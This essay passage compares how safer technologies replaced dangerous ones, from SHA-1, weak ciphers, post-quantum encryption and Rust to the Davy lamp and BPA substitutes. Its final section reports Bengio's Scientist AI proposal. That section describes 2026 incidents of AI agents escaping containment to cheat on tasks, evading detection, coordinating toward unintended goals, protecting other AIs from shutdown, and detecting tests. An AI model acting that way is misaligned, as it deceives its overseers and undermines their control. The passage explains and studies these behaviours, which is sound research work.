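For many years the usual hash function was SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995. In 2005 cryptographers showed that finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash would take about 2,000 times less work than expected. A stronger family of functions, SHA-2, already existed. NIST encouraged a rapid move to SHA-2 in 2006 and deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011. Also in 2011, an industry group of browser makers and certificate authorities recommended that all authorities abandon SHA-1 as soon as possible, according to Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014). Yet Mill estimated in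 *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* that about 90 per cent of encrypted websites were still using it in 2014.

Website owners had reasons not to switch to SHA-2 on their own. As Mill explains, a browser that accepts SHA-1 certificates from any site will also accept a forged one for a site that has moved to SHA-2, because the browser receives only the forgery. A site that switched alone was therefore no safer than before, and its *h* was close to zero. It also had to replace its certificates and could lose visitors, because some old browsers did not support SHA-2, as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, pointed out at the time.

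Each tonne of CFCs that a company cut did a little good, but a website that gave up SHA-1 was no safer until browsers rejected it. Until then, forgers could have used it against every website, even if 99 per cent of them had given it up.

In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would start warning users about SHA-1 certificates that ran past 2016. The warnings would escalate in stages, from a yellow triangle to a red cross. A group of certificate authorities complained about the schedule, citing an estimate that a forgery would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, and arguing that a practical attack was unlikely before 2018. Mill found this ridiculous, since governments could already afford the higher price. The authorities were also slightly too optimistic, since researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first two files with the same SHA-1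 hash in February 2017.

By then SHA-1 had nearly disappeared from everyday browsing. Certificate authorities had mostly stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reports that SHA-1's share of web use, as Firefox measured it, fell from 3.5 per cent in May 2016 to 0.8 per cent in October. Chrome was due to stop trusting public SHA-1 certificates at the end of January 2017, according to InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* (2016). Mozilla's ban reached all Firefox users the day after the researchers' announcement, and *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (Mozilla, 2017) estimates that it affected well under 0.1 per cent of traffic.

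Websites changed more slowly than these figures suggest. The Register's *Time's up for SHA-1 hash algo* (2017) describes a survey by the security company Venafi that found SHA-1 on 35 per cent of sites in November 2016 and on about a fifth the following March. Presumably most of the sites still using it had few visitors.

The ban itself therefore displaced very little. Its announcement more than two years earlier had prompted most of the switching. Chemical companies had similarly started looking for CFC substitutes when they expected a limit, but website owners already had a substitute available.

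Browser makers were constrained too. If an important site stops working, people tend to blame the browser and try another one, so Google took a risk by going first. When Chrome dropped MD5, an even older hash function, some schools and businesses had trouble because their network software still used it. Firefox had a similar problem with SHA-1 in January 2016. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* gives this as a reason for proceeding carefully. Mozilla then tested the ban on small groups of users. Both browsers also kept an exception for companies' private networks. Even so, one reader of Mill's article described having to keep an obsolete version of Internet Explorer to manage old devices.

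SHA-1 has lasted longer outside the web. NIST has set the end of 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack, as its deadline for ending all remaining uses. After that, the federal government will not buy encryption products that still contain it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*.

The three replacements did not spread in the order that their performance penalties would suggest:

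| Change | What users lost | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| DES to Triple DES | About two-thirds of their speed | Some financial companies had still not switched in 2009 |
| Triple DES to AES | No speed; AES was faster | Companies took about nine years on average to start |
| SHA-1 to SHA-2 | Visitors with very old browsers | Slow for nine years, then nearly complete within three |

AES had the smallest penalty but took about nine years to start spreading, while SHA-2 spread quickly across the web as soon as browser makers insisted on it. This supports the fourth view, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certificates are files that expire and need replacing anyway, while someone has to visit a cash machine to update it. Banks would probably have moved more slowly than websites even under a gatekeeper with Google's power.

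### Weak ciphers left over from the 1990s

Making a safer technology the default may not be enough if the old one remains available. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of strong encryption, so software companies gave their foreign customers weaker versions, often with 40-bit keys. DES has 65,536 times as many possible keys. Many programs supported both weak and strong ciphers so they could communicate with customers anywhere.

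The government relaxed the rules considerably in 2000. After that hardly anybody needed the weak ciphers, but removing them took work and had no obvious benefit, and in 2015 researchers found that many servers and browsers still supported them. Two computers have to agree on a cipher before they can communicate securely. As long as both would accept a weak one, even a connection that normally used a strong cipher was at risk. Strong ciphers had almost completely displaced weak ones, but much of the danger remained, and browser makers and server operators had to remove the weak ciphers altogether.

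The episode also shows that gatekeepers don't always favour safety. The weak ciphers existed because the US government wanted foreigners to have encryption it could break.

### Quantum-resistant encryption

A similar change is now under way. A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary one, and a large enough machine could break the key exchanges and signatures that the web has relied on for decades. AES with long keys should resist such attacks much better. Nobody has built a quantum computer that large, but someone could record encrypted messages today and read them once one exists, so anything that must stay secret for many years is already at risk. Few users know what a key exchange is, and they have no way of noticing this.

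NIST has standardised a quantum-resistant key exchange called ML-KEM and two signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, as MEA Tech Watch's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) reports. ML-KEM runs quickly, so the penalty is mainly in the size of the messages:

| | Common current method | Quantum-resistant method |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, browser to server | 32 bytes (X25519) | 1,184 bytes (ML-KEM-768) |
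| Key exchange, server to browser | 32 bytes (X25519) | 1,088 bytes (ML-KEM-768) |
| One signature | 64 bytes (ECDSA) | 2,420 bytes (ML-DSA-44) |

Browsers currently use the old and new key exchanges together. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes this hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, which recent versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support. The browser and server combine the results of both methods into one key, so an attacker would have to break both. If ML-KEM turned out to be weak, users would be no worse off than before. The hybrid sends 2,336 bytes instead of 64, but the extra data adds only about 0.1 per cent to a two-megabyte web page. The larger messages caused failures in some network equipment designed for smaller ones.

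Cloudflare enabled the hybrid for all the websites it serves in 2022, but few people used it at first because their browsers had to support it too. Use grew rapidly once the major browsers turned it on by default, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that most human traffic to Cloudflare had this protection by late October 2025. By April 2026 the share was over 65 per cent. Across all requests, including those from bots, the share rose from 32 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 57 per cent a year later, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses Cloudflare's data. Hardly any of these users can have chosen the protection deliberately.

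These figures cover one company's network, and only part of each connection. Cloudflare often fetches a page from the website's own server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that this second connection can use a different key exchange, so a page may have quantum-resistant protection for only part of the way. Cloudflare now checks which methods its customers' servers support and prefers a quantum-resistant one, but it can't upgrade those servers itself.

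Signatures are further behind because certificate authorities, browser makers and website operators all have to change, and an ML-DSA signature is 38 times as long as the one it replaces. The need is also less immediate, because an attacker can't impersonate a website in a connection that has already ended.

The deadlines are being moved earlier. In March 2026 Google set a 2029 target for completing the whole migration, and Cloudflare (2026) followed in April. *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026) explains that new research had suggested a smaller quantum computer than expected might be enough to break current encryption. A US executive order then told federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030, according to Cloudflare. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) brought its target forward again, to 2027, because AI was speeding up research. So far, the private gatekeepers have set earlier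 deadlines for themselves than the government has for its contractors.

### HAWK, a new standard that nearly was

Moving quickly to a new method is also risky, because cryptographers have had less time to look for its weaknesses. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK, an experimental quantum-resistant signature method by an international team that included researchers from Leiden and CWI. One of its attractions was its short signatures, which took up 555 bytes at the smaller standard setting, less than a quarter of the length of an ML-DSA signature. HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST process for choosing additional signature standards.

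On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) revealed an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their method the next day. The attack roughly halves the block size, a measure of how large a piece of the mathematical problem an attacker must solve at once. Because the work grows exponentially with block size, a task of 2¹²⁸ steps would shrink to about 2⁶⁴.

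No system in use was affected. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) finds the episode encouraging because the evaluation process worked as intended. Entrust sells security products, but the argument is reasonable because NIST had not yet approved HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. If the attack had come a few years later, after browsers had adopted HAWK, the gatekeepers who can protect everyone at once would instead have left them all exposed. A hybrid would limit the damage, which is a good reason to accept the longer messages.

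HAWK, ML-KEM and ML-DSA all depend on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, so people wondered whether the others were safe. Anthropic has since published more mathematics on lattice problems. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the new attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist, and that the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

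### Memory-safe programming languages

Programming languages are a different test of this view, because the old option can't simply be switched off. Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, which let programmers control a computer's memory directly. A small mistake can make a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, or use memory it has already released, and attackers can sometimes exploit this to take over a device. Memory flaws are usually more severe than other flaws and more likely to be exploited, according to the security company ThreatDown.

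Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Some, such as Java, do so partly by managing memory while the program runs, which makes them less suitable for the core of an operating system. Rust does most of the checking beforehand, when the compiler translates code into machine instructions, so programs lose little speed. But programmers must learn a strict language and connect their new code to all the existing C and C++. Some low-level tasks also require "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust relaxes a few of its rules. These blocks make up about 4 per cent of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system.

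Memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent over about the same period, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts it below 20 per cent for 2025.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the languages directly. Engineers have found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. This comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have been searching the older code for much longer. But even if engineers had found only 1% of the flaws in the Rust code, the true figure would be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than for C and C++.

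More surprisingly, Rust seems to save programmers' time. At Google, changes in Rust spend about 25 per cent less time in review than changes in C++, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although nobody assigned the work at random. If the figures are right, Rust brings a performance gain for new code instead of a penalty, at least after a team has learned the language.

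Google has still not rewritten Android, and new Rust code only slightly exceeded new C++ code in 2025. Replacing working code is expensive and can introduce errors, so *C* is high. New code replaces nothing and has to be written in some language anyway, much as a family buying its first refrigerator had no old machine to scrap.

Using a safer language only for new code helps more than one might expect, because programmers keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has 100 memory flaws, that programmers remove a fifth of the remaining ones each year, and that new C++ code adds 20 a year. The total stays at 100. If they write all new code in Rust, and it adds practically no memory flaws, the total falls to 80 after one year, 64 after two and 33 after five.

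Phone owners had no part in this decision and probably didn't know about it, which fits the fourth view well. But Google didn't forbid C++. It supported Rust, trained its engineers and let them use Rust where it suited them, and their own experience with it may have persuaded them to adopt it. That part looks more like the first view, with programmers as the users.

### Where nobody can change the default

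Every gatekeeper in these cases gave up fairly little. Google lost almost no business by rejecting SHA-1, and it gained better software by adopting Rust. The fourth view explains how a gatekeeper's choice spreads to everyone else, but not why the gatekeeper makes it. A gatekeeper whose income depended on the dangerous technology might well keep it as the default until a government or customers forced a change.

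In other cases there is no gatekeeper at all. IPv6 is a newer system of internet addresses, designed because the old one was running out of them. It isn't a safety technology, but it makes a useful comparison because in the third quarter of 2025 it was about as common on Cloudflare's network as quantum-resistant encryption:

| Share of requests to Cloudflare | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
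|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant encryption | 32.0% | 57.3% |
| IPv6 | 31.3% | 29.5% |

A few browser makers could give quantum-resistant encryption to most of their users in a software update. IPv6, by contrast, depends on thousands of network operators and website hosts. An operator that moves early gains little while everyone else still uses the old addresses, and nobody can turn those addresses off.

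Change can happen without a gatekeeper. Network operators have been adopting RPKI, a system for checking that a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. No single company can impose it, yet by late 2025 it covered 53.9 per cent of routes under the older address system, PPC Land reports. An operator that registers its routes makes them harder to hijack, so it gets some of the benefit, unlike a website that gave up SHA-1 on its own.

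A large customer can sometimes stand in for a gatekeeper. Cloudflare credits the US government's purchasing with encouraging both IPv6 and RPKI, and hopes the 2030 deadline for contractors will do the same for quantum-resistant encryption. That would help most with equipment and private networks that browser updates don't reach. Judging by the IPv6 figures, government purchasing can start a change but not complete it.

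## The view that safer technology moves or adds to danger: mine lamps and replacement chemicals

The first four views rest on the assumption that the world becomes less dangerous once a safer technology has spread. People who hold the fifth view doubt this for three reasons. If the safer technology makes a dangerous activity less risky, people will do more of it. If it replaces a dangerous product, it may carry a hazard that nobody tested for. And if it might replace the product but hasn't yet, the makers of the dangerous product will improve it and keep their customers.

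The first reply follows from the rule of choice. People hold back from a dangerous activity partly because they expect it to harm them, so a device that reduces this harm gives them less reason to hold back. If the activity increases enough, total harm stays the same or rises even though each use is safer. The usual example is the miner's safety lamp, a case in which a parliamentary committee tried to count the deaths.

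### How the Davy lamp worked

Coal gives off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can ignite it. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. James (2015) explains in *Safety Underground* that the disaster led to the founding of a society that asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. Until then, miners in gassy places had got their light from the steel mill, a wheel that somebody had to keep turning against a flint to make sparks. The light was poor, the turning was hard work, and the sparks could still ignite the gas.

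Davy's lamp of 1815 enclosed an oil flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Air and firedamp entered through the holes, and the gas could burn inside, but the wire absorbed so much heat from the burning gas that anything escaping was too cool to ignite the gas around the lamp. This worked only if the holes were small and the gauze was undamaged. According to Galloway, in *Annals of Coal Mining and the Coal Trade* (1898), John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north-east of England, used gauze with about 784 holes per square inch and carried a lens to check it. The lamp also served as a gas detector, because firedamp made its flame longer and bluer.

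Owners had financial reasons to avoid the gassiest seams. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), Buddle told the House of Lords that sinking a pit could cost more than £30,000 and that owners had never managed to insure a colliery. A lamp cost five or six shillings. It let owners work mines they could not have worked without it and reopen old ones that produced the best coal. The lamp completely displaced the steel mill, but it complemented gassy coal by making that coal worth digging.

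### Deaths before and after the lamp

Buddle also told the Lords, in an argument people still repeat, that the lamp had taken men into more dangerous mines. He thought this was why the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, although miners had the lamp for slightly under half of that time. Boyd wrote in *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) that Buddle said deaths had increased, but the transcript does not support this.

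A House of Commons committee did report an increase in 1835. It found 447 recorded deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20 per cent, and blamed greater output, larger mines and gassier seams. In the same year John Sykes used newspaper reports to count fatal mining accidents in the north-east. His figures, which Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reproduces, show a much steeper rise:

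| Period | Deaths | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–84 | 47 | |
| 1785–99 | 170 | +262% |
| 1800–14 | 323 | +90% |
| 1815–29 | 587 | +82% |

In percentage terms, though, deaths had been rising at least as fast before the lamp. Both counts probably also exaggerate the increase, because coroners seldom held inquests on miners until about 1814 and many early deaths must have gone unrecorded. The committee admitted that its returns were poor.

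Neither count allows for the growth of the industry. Boyd puts British output at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816. If it kept growing by the same amount each year, it averaged about 12 million tons in the committee's first period and 18 million in the second. Deaths per million tons would then have fallen by a fifth, from about 2.1 to 1.7. Even if output had stopped growing in 1816, the rate would have fallen slightly. These rates are useful only for showing the direction of change, because the committee's deaths must come from just part of the country. Incomplete returns from counties other than Northumberland and Durham recorded 954 deaths in 25 years, which is more per year than the committee counted in either period.

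Later historians find a clearer improvement. James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. Silvestre (2022), in *Productivity, Mortality, and Technology in European and US Coal Mining, 1800–1913*, measures deaths per worker. The north-east had the worst explosions of any British coalfield, but its deaths per worker also fell the most in the first half of the century, thanks to better control of gas. The lamp doesn't explain all of this improvement, because from the early 1820s managers on the River Wear were also splitting the air into separate currents and sending far more of it through their mines.

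Galloway raises a different objection, that the great explosions happened where miners were using candles. Miners in the north-east first cut passages through a seam, leaving pillars of coal to hold up the roof, and came back for the pillars later. They used lamps mainly when removing the pillars. While cutting the passages, they needed gunpowder to loosen the coal, and most managers thought it pointless to shield a flame next to a blast. Miners in the Midlands and Lancashire hardly used lamps.

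The Wallsend explosion of 18 June 1835 fits this account. It killed 102 people, 75 of them boys, the day after the Commons committee began its work. Investigators traced it to two men who had been blasting stone by naked light near doors that led to abandoned workings full of gas.

Galloway's evidence largely rules out the lamp as the source of ignition, but it doesn't refute Buddle's argument, since a candle could still ignite the gas in a mine that was worth opening only because of the lamp. Witnesses on both sides also had reasons to be biased. Buddle had 1,000 to 1,500 lamps in use every day and had always defended them, and the critics who blamed the lamp itself included two manufacturers of a competing model.

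### Dim light and moving air

The lamp moved some of the danger elsewhere. It gave about a quarter of the light of a candle, and in 1866 journalists from The Engineer had little doubt that the poor light was indirectly causing many deaths, according to the magazine's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*. Presumably a miner who could barely see the roof was slower to notice that it was about to fall. Some men unscrewed the top of the lamp to see better, and magistrates sent offenders to prison for up to three months.

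Moving air was also a problem. In 1822 the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney found that an explosive mixture moving at 5 feet per second would carry flame through the gauze. Air in the mines of the time usually moved at about 3 feet per second, but a miner walking into it at 4 feet per second exposed the lamp to a current of 7 feet per second.

Ventilation then improved. This helped miners, but Murray and Silvestre explain in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that the early lamps suited still air and that the currents from mechanical fans blew them out. A miner whose lamp went out might have to walk three miles to relight it, or risk relighting it where he stood. In 1868 Davy lamps still made up 60 per cent of the safety lamps in British mines. Hansard records an MP asking in August 1886 whether a colliery where 38 people had died in an explosion was still using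 Davy lamps. By then a Royal Commission had tested the Davy lamp and found it utterly unsafe in air moving faster than 6 feet per second.

### Harm per use and total harm

The Spectator called the safety lamp "a fatal gift" because it let owners send miners into seams too gassy for a naked flame, in a passage that Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry* quotes. That judgement is compatible with James's falling death rate, because the two concern different quantities:

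total harm = harm per use × number of uses.

If a safety improvement lowers harm per use by a fraction *r*, the number of uses must grow by *r*/(1 − *r*) to bring total harm back to where it was.

| Fall in harm per use | Growth in uses that restores the old total |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 95% | 1,900% |

So extra activity can easily cancel a small improvement but rarely a large one. On the rough figures above, the lamp belongs in the first row. Deaths per ton fell by a fifth while output grew by half, which gives the committee's 20 per cent rise in deaths (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

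French mines later in the century were an intermediate case, in which the risk to each miner fell but the number of deaths did not. Murray and Silvestre report that accidents killed 169 French coal miners in 1885 and about as many a year at the turn of the century. Between 1885 and 1903 output rose from 18 million to 33 million tons, so deaths per million tons fell from about 9.4 to 5.1. The workforce grew by two-thirds, so each miner's annual risk of dying in an accident fell by about 40 per cent.

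The growth of mining in France does not show that the safety gain was cancelled. Demand for coal from factories and railways was rising, so mines would probably have expanded even if they had stayed as dangerous as in 1885, and more miners would then have died. An increase in use counts against a safety improvement only if the improvement caused it. Buddle's argument is stronger than most because he pointed to mines that could not have opened without the lamp.

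### Bisphenol A and its relatives

A substitute can also turn out to carry a hazard equal to or different from the one it replaces, a problem called regrettable substitution. Refrigerator makers, for example, adopted CFCs because they were safe to breathe, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer. The example toxicologists have studied most closely in recent years is bisphenol A (BPA).

Manufacturers use BPA to make hard, clear polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins in food packaging, and it is also in thermal paper receipts. It disrupts hormones, partly by acting like oestrogen. The European Chemicals Agency listed it as a substance of very high concern in 2017. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* reports that legal restrictions and public worry encouraged manufacturers to switch to close relatives, mostly bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF). Products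 made with these could carry the label "BPA-free". All three molecules have two phenol rings (six carbon atoms with an oxygen-hydrogen group attached) and differ in the short link between them.

Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed the 32 studies that existed at the time. Most had tested for hormonal activity, and they found that BPS and BPF acted in similar ways to BPA and with a potency of the same order of magnitude. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives average oestrogenic potencies from this literature, with BPA as 1:

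| Chemical | Average oestrogenic potency (BPA = 1) |
|---|---|
| BPA | 1 |
| BPS | 0.32 |
| BPF | 1.07 |

These averages, which make BPS look like a modest improvement, come from tests on the two main oestrogen receptors. In tests on receptors in the cell membrane, BPS was at least as potent as the natural hormone oestradiol. BPS and BPF may also last longer in the environment than BPA, according to *Effects of Bisphenol A on the Risk of Developing Obesity*, which would add a new hazard.

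None of this proves that BPS harms people as much as BPA does. Of the 32 studies, 25 used only cells or other laboratory preparations rather than living animals, and a chemical's potency at a receptor is little indication of how much of it gets there. A later review, *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology*, concludes that the findings support neither the assumption that all the substitutes are safer nor the claim that every one is worse, though buyers of BPA-free products presumably expected them to be safer.

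### Why a narrow search finds a close relative

BPS was a predictable choice for manufacturers. A company that has to give up a chemical wants a replacement that works in the same machines and gives the product the same properties, because that limits both the loss of performance and the cost of switching. A chemical with nearly the same structure is the most likely to qualify. If that structure also causes the hazard, as with the two rings that help bisphenols act on oestrogen receptors, the cheapest replacement is likely to have the same hazard.

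Restricting a single named chemical does not prevent this. A product made with BPS will pass a test for BPA, whatever BPS does to hormones. Gaps in knowledge make the problem worse, because an unstudied chemical has no bad results against it. A company might have ten candidates, five well studied and five not, with two hazardous chemicals in each group. If it rejects only the known hazards, eight candidates remain, two of them hazardous. If it then chooses at random, it has a 25 per cent chance of a regrettable substitution. If it chooses only from the unstudied ones because they have caused no controversy, the chance is 40 per cent.

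Alternatives assessment is meant to avoid this. The assessor starts with the job the chemical does and compares all the ways of doing it, including using different materials or going without. Each candidate is checked for many kinds of harm, and missing data count as a reason for doubt. In the invented example, the company would keep only the three candidates that researchers had studied and found clean. It might well have to pay more or redesign the product. *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* notes that some manufacturers replaced BPA with plastics outside the bisphenol family, such as polypropylene.

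No assessment can test for a harm that nobody has thought of, such as ozone damage in 1930. But an assessor could have noticed then that CFCs hardly break down. A long-lasting chemical is riskier than a short-lived one because it keeps accumulating while people find out what it does.

### Did steam improve the sailing ship?

In 1967 W. H. Ward gave the name "sailing ship effect" to the idea that an old technology improves faster when a new one threatens it. He claimed that sailing ships had improved more in the 50 years after the steamship arrived than in the 300 years before. S. C. Gilfillan had made a similar point in *Inventing the Ship* (1935). Builders of sailing ships may have worked harder to keep their customers, or borrowed ideas from steamships.

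If makers of dangerous products respond in the same way, promoting a safer rival could backfire. Any improvement in the dangerous product's performance raises *V*, the performance a user gives up by switching, so the safer technology has to improve too just to keep *V* from growing. The fireproof booths that kept nitrate film in use in cinemas were a milder response of this kind, since they made the film less dangerous without making it better to project.

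Historians doubt that sailing ships are an example of the sailing ship effect. John Howells argued in 2002 that sail and steam served different markets in the 1860s and 1870s, and that sailing ships may have improved because the firms that ran them were competing with one another. Sandro Mendonça found in 2013 that sailing ships were modernised before steamships were effective competitors. The economists Nicola De Liso and Giovanni Filatrella have built a mathematical model that produces the effect, which shows that it is possible but not how common it is. Steamships did displace sailing ships, so the improvements at most delayed the change.

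### How to tell whether a gain was cancelled

Anyone who claims that a safety gain was cancelled has to show that total harm was at least as high as it would have been without the improvement. For the lamp, the most useful evidence would be a list of deaths by seam. Buddle would be right if at least as many miners died in the seams that opened because of the lamp as the lamp saved in other seams.

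The next best test would be to compare coalfields, much as Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with other chemicals. Mines in the north-east used the lamp widely, while those in the Midlands hardly used it, so if the lamp added to the danger, explosion deaths should have grown faster in the north-east. The surviving counts are too poor to show whether they did. Deaths per worker fell in the north-east, which is evidence that the average miner there became safer, but the workforce also grew, so total deaths may still have risen.

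Falling levels of BPA in people's bodies would prove little by themselves, because related bisphenols such as BPS and BPF have to be counted too. An American study found BPA in 96 per cent of urine samples, BPS in 89 per cent and BPF in 67 per cent, so at least 85 per cent contained both BPA and BPS. If a person's BPA falls by 10 units and BPS rises by 10, the average potencies imply that oestrogenic activity falls by the equivalent of 6.8 units of BPA, about two-thirds of the fall there would have been without the added BPS. If BPF rises by 10 units instead, activity increases by the equivalent of 0.7 units of BPA.

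## The case that a safer kind of AI could replace goal-seeking agents

BPS was a doubtful replacement for BPA because it kept the part of the molecule that acts on hormones. Some AI researchers have a similar worry about fixing today's agents one fault at a time. They think the danger comes from how developers train the agents, so each corrected version will carry much the same hazard until the training changes. They therefore want a substitute for the agents.

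### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate human writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and developers adjust it to make the behaviour they reward more likely. They reward correct answers, success at tasks involving software tools, and behaviour that human raters approve of.

In September 2026, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that both of these stages contributed to that year's incidents. AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The people who wrote the pretraining text had goals, including survival and control over their circumstances, and a model that imitates their writing picks up patterns that go with those goals.

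Reinforcement learning produces a system that acts as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so such a system may protect itself even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Raters also tend to reward flattery, and they can't penalise misconduct they don't notice.

Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour will become more serious as models improve, because a larger model trained for longer is better at finding whatever earns the reward. The incidents fit the hypotheses but don't show how much each stage contributed. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio mentioned experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He found this hard to explain by reward-seeking but easy to explain by imitation, since people protect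 others like themselves. But the September post points out that reward-seeking agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to cooperate.

He concedes that nobody can be sure the companies' current methods will fail. But he wants an alternative because he considers even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable, and because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

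### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The central component is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

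Before training, software would convert the raw text into two kinds of records. Most would be communication acts, which record only that somebody said something, and far fewer would be factual records.

| Raw material | Record in the training data | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A web page claims that the Earth accelerates upwards | This page made that claim in 2025 | Communication act |
| Somebody writes "Hello!" | This person wrote "Hello!" | Communication act |
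| A program runs and prints a number | This program outputs this number | Fact |
| A mathematician proves a theorem | The theorem is true | Fact |

The predictor then learns to explain the records. If the record is that someone claimed X, the possible explanations must include X being true, and the predictor has to assign that a probability. Other explanations might involve the speaker's motives or culture.

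An invented example shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and an expert would assert it 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. If the expert asserts it, the odds that it is true triple from 1:4 to 3:4, and its probability rises to 43 per cent. If a hundred websites then copy the expert without checking, the probability should stay at 43 per cent, because they would have copied a false claim just as readily. A model that learns to imitate all 101 texts learns mainly that people assert the claim.

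The predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach from its starting assumptions (the prior) and all the data. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior and the data, and never on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because it has too little data.

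The factual records come mostly from mathematics, computing and scientific measurement, but people will also want to ask about politics or psychology, where verified answers are rare. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the factual records are mainly meant to teach the predictor the format, so that users can ask "is X true?" instead of "what would a person say about X?" on any subject. If the format doesn't carry over well, he expects probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would at least show that the predictor is uncertain. That is plausible, but the predictor could also misinterpret the question and give a confident answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that the format will carry over and suggest testing this, for example by checking that answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated.

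For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor gives each one a probability. For instance, a proof sketch may justify more confidence in a theorem than a first impression does. People can read and check these statements. The network might still contain knowledge that never appears in words, a problem that the July paper only partly addresses.

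### Training that ignores the effects of answers

AI researchers had considered question-answering systems long before this and found a flaw. If training rewards a system for the accuracy of its future predictions, the system can benefit from making events easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match.

Scientist AI would avoid this by learning only from a fixed set of past data. The results of its answers must not influence its training, a requirement that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Developers must not even compare several versions after release and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since a version could do well on that test by influencing events. They may still record what happened and use it as ordinary data to train the next predictor. The predictor can forecast the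 effects of its own answers if asked, but training never favours one effect over another.

To define the requirement precisely, Bengio and colleagues imagine relabelling possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if the relabelling does not affect how training changes the predictor. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's forecasts influence its direction. Swapping left and right turns a pull towards +5 into a pull towards −5, so a predictor that treats the two directions alike cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the marker to 0, which the swap leaves in place. The definition therefore excludes many but not all hidden goals, and they have not analysed how much protection it would give in realistic settings.

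A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 10 per cent plus half of whatever probability the AI announces. Announcing 10 per cent would make the true chance 15 per cent, but announcing 20 per cent would make it 20 per cent, so that forecast would be correct. Some questions have more than one answer that would prove correct if announced. For example, a trusted election forecast might come true whichever candidate it named. Separate code called the scaffold, rather than the predictor, chooses between such answers using explicit rules that people can inspect.

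### The guardrail

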